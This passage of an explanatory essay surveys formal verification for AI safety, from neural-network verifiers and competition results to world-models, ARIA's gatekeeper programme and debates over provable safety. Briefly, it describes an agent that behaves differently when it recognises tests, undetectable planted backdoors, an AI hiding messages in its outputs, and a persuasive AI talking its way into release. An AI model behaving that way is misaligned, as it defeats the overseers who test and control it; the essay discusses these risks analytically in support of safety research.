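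Santos-Grueiro recommends that testers also examine a system's internal computations, since two systems that behave alike may compute their answers differently. He does not claim that current tools for this can support strong guarantees. A more direct approach is to prove something about the network's parameters. They determine its output for every possible input, so the proof can cover inputs nobody has tried.

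### Verifying a small network by hand

Suppose we want to prove that the network y = relu(x) + relu(−x) outputs at most 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1.

The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the range of each unit in turn. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, relu(x) and relu(−x) both lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because the method ignores that the two units can't both be positive.

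We can fix this by splitting the problem on the sign of x:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then relu(x) = x and relu(−x) = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, then relu(x) = 0 and relu(−x) = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every allowed input, so y ≤ 1. Within each case the network contains no bends, and simple algebra is enough.

The trouble is that the number of cases can grow exponentially. If a network has n inputs, each feeding its own copy of this small network, there are 2^n combinations of signs, or 1,048,576 for 20 copies. If we only add up the outputs, we can avoid most of this work by treating each copy separately. But in a trained network, the units in one layer usually feed all the units in the next, so we have to consider their effects together, and n units may need 2^n cases.

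Modern verifiers avoid many of these splits by replacing each bend with a straight line. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, which proves the result without any splitting. Interval bounds do not capture this cancellation because they keep only the range of each unit and discard how the units depend on x. In larger networks, the straight-line bounds can also be too loose. A verifier then uses a procedure called branch and bound, which splits one unit into its two cases, calculates new bounds for each, and continues splitting only where the bounds are still inconclusive.

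No known method is fast for every network, and a set of test problems by Edoardo Manino helps explain why. He turned logical formulas into networks, so that verifying a network shows whether some choice of true and false values satisfies its formula. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit relu(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" is false and 0 if it is true. The expression relu(a) − relu(2a − 1) is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it detects inputs that are neither true nor false. A formula can be satisfied exactly when some input makes all of these quantities zero.

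Most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly decide, for every such formula, whether it can be satisfied. If they are right, no method can quickly verify every network either. A fixed network always finishes its calculation, so Rice's theorem does not rule out an exact answer. As with Pérez-Acle's time-limited programs, the answer can be found in principle but may take too much computation. Particular networks can still be easy to verify. Four verifiers solved all 100 of Manino's problems, which had up to 100 variables.

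### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, which adapted a standard algorithm for linear inequalities to networks of relu units and split units into cases only when necessary. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft.

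Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers answered all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

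The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part in 2025 and that the main track had 16 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 verifiers and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

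Most of the questions concern local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. For an image x and a small number ε, the property is:

for every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each colour value, the network gives x′ the correct label for x.

The table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on some of the networks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unanswered |
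|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after changes to between one and all of the pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | Up to 67 million | 2 | Output stays on one side of a given number | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued parameters | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Same label after small changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
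| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | 30 | Same class for reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Safe states lead only to safe states | 6 | 6 | 0 |

VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN resolved every query about it. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The difficulty also depends on the set of inputs the proof must cover and the kind of calculation the network does. A small change to a photograph probably leaves most of VGG16's units fixed on or off, leaving few units for which the verifier must consider both cases.

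Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed one set of problems, trained a classifier for small photographs to resist changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value. It labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of all the test images would keep their correct labels under such changes. For another network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

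### Robust is not the same as harmless

A robustness proof for VGG16 covers only small variations of one chosen photograph. It doesn't cover new photographs or what a machine does with the label. None of the properties in the competition is that a system does no harm, and nobody knows how to write that as a condition on pixel values.

Two groups of problems come closer to safety in the ordinary sense. In one, small networks classify sentences so that a chatbot can recognise when a user asks for medical advice or whether it is a machine. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and turned every version into a list of 30 numbers. They asked whether the network gives the correct class everywhere in the smallest box that contains these lists. The proofs do not cover the much larger network that turned the sentences into numbers. A box also contains points that match no actual sentence,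 so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless.

The other group concerns controllers for tasks such as balancing or steering. The property must hold throughout a bounded set of states, not just near a few examples. It requires that every state the certificate marks as safe is within the safety limits, and that every step from such a state leads to another state marked as safe. The proof uses the same induction as the one for the payment wrapper. However, the networks are tiny, and the proof assumes that its description of how the controlled machine moves is correct.

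The verifiers are also part of the trusted base. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results, or missing counterexamples, for 8 of the 13 verifiers. Agate, a new and unfinished verifier, had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug, and α,β-CROWN had one. Many verifiers also model a network's calculations with exact real numbers, but computers round the result of each calculation, so a network that was proved safe may slightly exceed a safety limit when it runs. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that independent software can check, which would remove most of the verifier from the trusted base.

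### Transformers and language models

Language models use the transformer design, whose internal multiplications and exponentials are harder to bound than ReLU units. The two vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. These two models labelled only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 robustness properties for these transformers. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. But the designers had already removed almost every image for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "robust" would have scored just as well. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems, which is a reason to wait for independent confirmation. The competition also included image generators, some of them based on transformers, in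 a group with up to 68 million parameters. α,β-CROWN answered 20 of the 21 questions about this group, but only five inputs vary in these questions.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method is meant to establish that the model's prediction of the next word fragment stays the same when the numbers representing its input change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

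These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method relies on estimated error limits multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at that radius, but sampling exposed some false certificates. With a factor of 2, sampling found none, which is evidence that the certificates are reliable but does not rule out rarer errors. Even a perfect certificate would cover only one predicted fragment, and a harmful plan may take thousands. GPT-3, released in 2020, was also about 1,400 times as large as the smallest version of GPT-2.

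### Shorter proofs through understanding

Splitting into cases treats a network as an arbitrary formula. If we understood how the network works, we might prove more with less computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's parameters to work out what algorithm it has learned. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proposed using such explanations to write compact proofs, which a computer can check much faster than it could try every input.

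In one study, researchers trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list. If the list has four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63, running the network on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible lists gives its exact accuracy.

A shorter proof can use the algorithm that the network seems to have learned, which is to pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. We can check from the parameters how much more attention a larger number gets than a smaller one, and whether the network copies each number correctly. There are only 64², or 4,096, pairs of numbers to compare. If the larger number always gets more attention by a big enough margin, the network must be right on every list that these margins cover. The proof therefore guarantees a minimum accuracy over all lists.

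Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks, using four list lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, and strategies based on more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees for proofs of the same length. This makes a proof a useful test of an explanation, because an explanation that leaves out something important about the network will give a weak guarantee.

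The main obstacle to short proofs was "structureless errors". A network implements its algorithm only approximately, and the small deviations have no pattern that a proof could use. A short proof has to assume the worst case for each deviation and add them all up, even though most of the deviations cancel out in practice. These worst cases compound as layers are added.

Follow-up work has extended the method to other small networks. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their explanation of how the networks work led to proofs that ran about three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues derived compact bounds for part of a network that adds numbers on a clock face. These tasks have precise right answers and few enough inputs to try them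 all, so researchers can check the method but don't need it yet. The guarantees also concern average accuracy, so a network with a proven accuracy of 99.9% could still fail on the input that matters most.

A network may be especially hard to understand if someone has tried to hide something in it. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant behaviour in some kinds of trained models so that no efficient method can detect it. A clean inspection therefore cannot replace knowing who trained the model and how.

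### Limits on how often a system fails

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the cases they cover. An empirical guarantee covers only tested inputs, a distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn from an assumed distribution, and a universal guarantee covers every possible input. They argue that no method acting on the AI itself gives a universal guarantee. The proofs about ACAS Xu and VGG16 are exceptions for small, precisely defined regions of inputs. For complex behaviour in language models, though, their claim fits the evidence so far, and distributional guarantees are a more realistic aim.

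Suppose a system completes 10,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.0003. Any higher failure rate would have led to at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.0003.

A widely used agent could take 10 million actions, and at a failure rate of 0.0003 it would fail about 3,000 times. Lowering the limit on the failure rate to one in 10 million would require about 30 million trials without a failure. Even that might not be enough if a single failure could do irreversible damage on a large scale.

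The calculation also assumes that the developers ran the test once. If they tested 20 different systems, each with a true failure rate of 0.0003, about one of them would pass by luck, and its clean record would not justify releasing it.

Most importantly, the limit applies to real use only if real situations follow the same distribution as the tests. If the tests left out 1% of real situations, and the system always fails in those, it would fail 100,000 times in 10 million actions despite its perfect test record. Ray's certificate for run-time judges depends on the same assumption. A system that recognises tests can violate this assumption in every situation at once, as the conditional agent in the lava simulation did.

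Some methods apply this kind of statistics to language models. Moon and Varshney describe C³LLM, which calculates confidence limits for the risk of harmful answers in multi-turn conversations. It finds failures that single-question tests miss.

BEAVER, a method from 2025, removes the sampling error. A language model assigns an exact probability to each possible next word fragment, so a program can add up the probabilities of groups of replies without drawing samples. BEAVER works for safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense, such as "never reveal this phone number".

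For example, suppose a model can begin its reply to a prompt in three ways, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The program finds that every reply beginning the first way is acceptable and that the second beginning already reveals the number, but it has not yet explored the third. The probability of an acceptable reply must then be between 60% and 70%, and exploring further will narrow the range.

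This is a proof about a trained language model, and it requires no assumption about the model's objective. But it covers one prompt at a time, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. It also needs a precise rule for which texts are acceptable. BEAVER has been used to check requirements such as correct formatting, no leaks of personal information and no known weaknesses in generated code, all of which are much easier to define than harm.

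### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group founded by Paul Christiano, has proposed using heuristic arguments, which are less certain than proofs but might work on large networks. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu called this assumption the presumption of independence in a 2022 paper.

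The network relu(x) + relu(−x) illustrates this. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and we want to estimate the average of the product relu(x) × relu(−x). Each unit has an average of 1/4, so if we presume they are independent, the estimate is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If we then notice that the two units are never positive together, we can add to the argument that their product is always zero and revise the estimate to 0.

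A proof could not have led to the answer 1/16, because it must account for every possible connection before reaching a conclusion. Proofs about networks are so long for the same reason. A heuristic argument can treat Gross and colleagues' structureless errors as random noise that mostly cancels out, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst case. If heuristic arguments worked at scale, developers could use them to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action even if it is too rare to appear in tests.

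A heuristic estimate can be too high or too low, and the argument behind it doesn't limit the error. The most dangerous connections between conditions may be the ones nobody has noticed. If a system behaves well except when several unusual conditions occur together, an estimate that treats those conditions as independent would make the system look safer than it is.

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small transformer language models. One method extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, which more closely resembles a heuristic argument. The other searched for inputs that produce the rare output and corrected for the search. Both gave better estimates than plain random sampling, and the search method did best. Both require a precisely defined distribution of inputs, which developers do not have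 for the situations an AI agent will meet in use.

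## Can a proof cover effects in the physical world?

A proof about a trained network covers nothing beyond the network's output. If that output opens a valve or steers a car, any harm happens in the physical world, so a proof that rules out the harm has to include a description of the relevant part of that world. Engineers wrote such descriptions, for dams for example, long before modern AI.

### A dam and a storm

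Suppose an AI runs a hydroelectric dam. The reservoir holds up to 10 million cubic metres of water, and the gates can release up to 100 cubic metres a second. A small program, the controller, stands between the AI and the gates and reads the volume of water at the start of each hour. If the volume is at most 9.64 million cubic metres, the AI may choose how much to release during that hour. If the volume is higher, the controller opens the gates fully for the whole hour.

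The claim is that the dam never overflows if the inflow stays below 100 cubic metres a second. There are two cases:

- If the hour starts with at most 9.64 million cubic metres, the river adds less than 360,000 during the hour. The volume stays below 10 million even if the AI releases nothing.
- If the hour starts with more than that, the gates release 100 cubic metres a second and the river brings in less, so the volume falls.

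By induction, a reservoir that starts below its limit stays below it. This argument relies on an assumption about the weather but, like the payment theorem, on none about the AI's goals.

Now a storm raises the inflow to 130 cubic metres a second. Even with the gates fully open, the reservoir gains 30 cubic metres a second, or 108,000 an hour. Starting from 9.64 million, it overflows after three hours and twenty minutes. The controller did what its designers intended, and the proof remains valid because it established only what happens while the inflow stays below 100 cubic metres a second.

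The dam could also do harm even if every assumption were true. If a village downstream floods whenever the gates release more than 80 cubic metres a second, the controller will flood it each time the reservoir gets too full, because the specification covers only overflow. Better rainfall data would help with the storm but wouldn't prevent this flooding.

### World-model, specification and verifier

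Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, want to extend this kind of proof to advanced AI. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components: a world-model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI satisfies the specification according to the world-model. For the dam, the world-model is the water balance with its limit on inflow, the specification is the rule against overflowing, and the two-case argument serves as the verifier.

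The definition is broader than the word "guaranteed" suggests. The verifier may supply a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an asymptotic estimate, which approaches the correct value only as computing time grows. An operator who stops the calculation after a day may not know how far off the estimate is.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that physical safety requires a world-model. Without one, they say, we can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, which is not enough to tell a helpful message about a pump from a deadly one. They rank world-models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies their ranking to the dam.

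| Level | World-model | At the dam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | An AI trained on old operating records |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A network that predicts the water level |
| 2 | A learned collection of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Many flood models, weighted by how well they fit the data |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | A flood model that hydrologists have checked throughout |
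| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | A water balance derived from the conservation of mass |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | "Never order the gates to close while the gauge reads above 9.64 million" |

The payment wrapper and verified action interfaces belong to level 5. Their proofs need no model of the outside world, but they restrict only what the system sends out. The rule about the gauge still holds if the gauge is broken, but the dam can overflow anyway. A designer can also mix levels, for example by using a strong model of the gates and a weaker one of the people who operate them.

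People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest listing things a person might do and proving the system safe for each, without predicting which will happen. This could work for an operator who can only press one of five buttons. But a person who reads free text from a persuasive AI might do almost anything, including releasing the AI. A verifier that allowed for every reaction would therefore have to reject almost every message.

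### Putting a number on the model's errors

A guarantee can take account of doubts about the world-model. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and that the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps according to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that we should then expect the real system to be safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If the chance of an unexpectedly large inflow is one in a million per hour, the dam has at least a 99.1% chance of staying safe for a year. Over 50 years, or 438,000 hours, this minimum falls to about 65%. The true chance of staying safe may be higher, because a large inflow does no damage when the reservoir is half empty.

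The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from river records, using the same calculation as for a system that has passed every test. To be 95% confident that ε is at most one in a million, we would need about 3 million independent hours without such an inflow, or roughly 340 years of records. But flows in nearby hours are not independent, because floods last for days, and a changing climate makes old records less relevant. The final figure depends on both the proof and this estimate, so it is no more reliable than the estimate.

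A small error can also accumulate. Suppose an AI's learned forecast may underestimate the inflow by 5 cubic metres a second. If the true inflow is 105 when the forecast is 100, the reservoir gains 18,000 cubic metres an hour with its gates fully open, and its spare capacity of 360,000 cubic metres fills in 20 hours. Gates that could release 105 would fix this only if 5 is the largest possible error, and past data can't establish that because they give only the largest error so far.

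Learned models are especially unreliable in new situations, where many of them are confidently wrong, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. In theory, the remedy is to keep every model that fits the data and weight each by its probability, as Bengio and colleagues do in their harm bounds. Exact calculations of this kind are usually infeasible. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend approximations that approach the right answer as computation increases, but the error at any particular moment is again uncertain.

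A learned model can be useful without a certified limit on its error. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody proved how far the springs' behavior could deviate from that of real rubber, but the robot didn't need such a proof to beat many human players.

### The gatekeeper

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes its central idea as a gatekeeper, an AI that works out the real-world consequences of another AI's behaviour and keeps that AI within agreed limits. Building one takes three steps:

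1. Frontier AI systems help human experts write a mathematical model of the task's surroundings and a specification of safety. The experts audit both.
2. Other AI systems search for a proof that limits the probability of harm. A separate checker, itself formally verified, confirms the proof.
3. A training process turns a powerful AI into a network that is easier to verify, so that the search in step 2 can succeed.

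The gatekeeper lies between containment and the objective-based approach. Like a container, it restricts the AI's actions from outside, and its proof does not depend on the AI's objective. But its specification refers to consequences, not just to actions such as payments as a container's policy does, so somebody has to define harm. Designers of safe objectives face a similar problem.

Writing a safety specification is somewhat easier than writing an objective. An agent with an objective keeps looking for ways to get more of it, so small errors in the objective can have large effects. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, with nothing more to gain after that. The specification also only has to rule out unacceptable outcomes, so a cautious designer can rule out too much and lose some usefulness without losing safety.

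Even a solution that meets its specification might hide a message or serve some other purpose of the AI. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, has proposed also requiring a proof that no other solution exists. For example, there is only one right answer when the task is to find the cheapest delivery schedule, with a fixed rule for ties. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This extends the reasoning about short answers from an oracle to outputs of any length, but few practical tasks have a specification precise enough to leave only one solution.

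### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro go further than Dalrymple and colleagues by claiming that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI. Their plan covers hardware as well as software. Secure chips would check a proof of compliance before any dangerous machine acted, and Tegmark and Omohundro compare this check to a law of physics that the machine cannot break. In their example, terrorists use AI to design and spread a virus. None of the design software, the data centre's processors, the DNA synthesiser or the drones would run without a proof of safety.

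They expect the verified systems to be ordinary programs rather than neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would rewrite these as programs with proofs attached. Protection would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then extend to the processors that run advanced AI.

Their main argument is that if a system has no proof of safety, a malicious AI will very likely find a vulnerability and exploit it. That is plausible for large programs, in which people keep finding security flaws. It doesn't follow from logic alone, since a safe program may have no proof that a given checker accepts. It is more doubtful that a proof would stop such an AI, because an intelligent adversary could deliberately break the model's assumptions, as the storm happened to do in the dam example. Omohundro has since made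 the similar point that an engineer's formulas for the strength of steel beams fail if an adversary has tampered with their manufacture.

The claim that proof is the "only path to guaranteed control" is also nearly true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. The more substantive claim is that nothing less than a proof would be good enough, and the paper supports this mainly by citing how capable an adversarial AI might become.

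In later discussions, Omohundro described the aim as protecting infrastructure from AI attacks without proving anything about the AI itself. One reader objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and said that his final design requires all AIs to operate under one proven infrastructure. This requirement amounts to assuming effect exclusivity for the whole world.

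### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal safety proofs would not give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His first objection is that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in its onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure from about 50% to 40%.

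Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, and that every branch of engineering has models and design rules based on it. Others in the discussion doubted this, pointing out that engineers use different approximations for each kind of problem, take many of them from experiments, and overbuild to suppress effects they cannot model. Overbuilding supports Omohundro's point that a proof needs limits rather than exact predictions, but engineers get the limits for a river from its flood history, which a theory of particles does not supply.

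Dickson's other main objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence cannot harm anyone, he argued, we would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell, with 2 billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. We would also need data about the body's initial state. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same detail would take up a million times as much.

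The defenders gave two different replies. Omohundro said that nobody had proposed an automatic test of whether DNA is safe. Instead, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesiser would provably refuse all others. This is a containment proof about a narrow interface, and it needs no biology. It is more modest than the requirement in his original paper with Tegmark that biochemical designs be "provably safe for humans". The board would also have to consider combinations, since someone might join approved fragments into a dangerous sequence.

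Ammann defended the more ambitious version. She proposed comparing every protein that a virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. The model would be deliberately pessimistic, so it would rule out some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body. She acknowledged that this is beyond current capabilities. It also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson had already mentioned another, in which somebody inserts a sequence directly into human cells.

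He also asked how a buyer would know that their synthesiser matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggested cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular machine, but she accepted that people would still have to trust that the hardware had not been altered.

A similar difficulty arises with software. Another participant imagined a program that sends ordinary requests to a database on the internet, where one request triggers an unknown bug. We can prove that the program works as intended, but to prove that it harms nothing else, we would need to describe everything it might reach, including undiscovered faults.

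### Hatfield-Dodds and the lock

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates claim too much. He gives three reasons in *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

One objection is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Ammann largely agrees but replies that the guarantees concern the world-model and the AI's outputs, so nobody has to verify the large network that proposes those outputs. This reply works only if the network can express its solution in a form that is easy to check, such as a schedule or a small control program.

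His second reason is that even with a world-model and a specification, we still have to be convinced that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world and that a world-model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. The first argument is good, but the second is weaker because an attacker has to predict the results of one plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan the attacker might choose.

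Third, he doubts the proposal to use AI only as a tool that writes verified software. He expects machine learning to outperform such software at many tasks. A user could also turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro answers that the machines carrying out those actions should require proofs too, which again depends on securing nearly all such machines.

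In an exchange with Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring a system while it runs is an excellent idea but would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to anyone who calls such a guarantee unconditional, but if the guarantee depends on a condition, a monitor can check whether that condition still holds. If the inflow reaches 130 while the reservoir holds 7 million cubic metres, raising an alarm and fully opening the gates would leave nearly 28 hours to evacuate the valley.

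Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well.

The disagreement led to a bet. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) had proposed several projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. If the locks exist, experts who have seen the design have until the end of 2027 to pick one. He wins if they succeed and loses if they make credible attempts and fail.

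The bet is still open, and its first deadline is less than three months away. The odds imply that Hatfield-Dodds thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning. A lock is a good test because it is small, mechanical and entirely under its designer's control, but the proof would still have to cover every tool somebody might push into the keyhole.

### What ARIA has built

ARIA originally divided its programme into three areas. The first was to produce a language for models and specifications, with a checker for proofs. The second was to train a controller for a complex system, at least in simulation. The controller had to have proven limits on its probability of failure and outperform controllers without such limits. The third was to put such systems to use. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams started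 work on applications in 2025. One Oxford team planned to use machine learning to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid, where companies had not adopted such methods because the methods lacked safety guarantees.

ARIA cancelled the second area, which was meant to supply the central demonstration. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists £18 million for the main contract. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, the programme's leadership said they would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. They had come to expect ordinary frontier models to soon have many of the capabilities that the contract was supposed to develop.

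By mid-2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had refocused on mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity. Ammann had become its director and Dalrymple was its technical adviser. ARIA does not appear to have published any demonstration of a gatekeeper with a proven numerical limit on harm in a physical system. The change is a reasonable bet on better AI, but it also moves the programme towards software, where the world-model describes a computer and the difficulties of modelling rivers and people mostly do not arise.

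### AI-written proofs

Dickson accepted that AI would probably help prove theorems, but doubted that it would help with models and specifications before it was too late. Evidence so far supports the first part of that prediction. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that AI systems produced verified code for 82% of test problems in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On a related task, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

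In 2026, Google DeepMind used AI agents to write a mathematical proof of the encryption protocol in Signal, a private messaging app. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents worked on the compiled program that a processor runs, so the proof doesn't have to assume that the compiler is correct. The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol and another 5.3 million to show that the program's instructions match a formal description of the processor.

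Google DeepMind's verification of part of the Signal protocol took four weeks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. The original proof of seL4 took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines. The comparison is rough, because DeepMind did not disclose the cost, covered only parts of the protocol, and benefited from earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation. AI-written proofs may also be longer than necessary. Still, in a useful test on old versions of Signal with known flaws, the agents identified the flaws and showed that the proof could not be completed.

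The DeepMind team still had to decide what to prove, and the agents drafted definitions of how the processor, its memory and Linux behave. A mistake in those definitions would be a mistake in the world-model, and a proof checker would not detect it. The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for human review. If that means 1% of the 5.3 million lines, people had about 53,000 lines to read, more than most of them could check carefully in four weeks.

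Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several companies hope to verify ordinary software in hours or days instead of years. Clark Barrett, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is one of the founders. Metz notes that someone must first write a specification for each application, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that happens once people use the software.

AI has therefore removed much of the labour of writing proofs, at least for some software, and the main constraint is now writing specifications. AI can draft those too, but the empty clause in one of the PocketFlow proofs shows that a draft can pass every automatic check and still restrict nothing. Signal was also a favourable case, because cryptographers have spent decades agreeing on mathematical definitions of a secure message. Hydrologists can state when a dam overflows, but someone must also decide how much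 flooding downstream is acceptable, and how often, if the specification is to protect the village.
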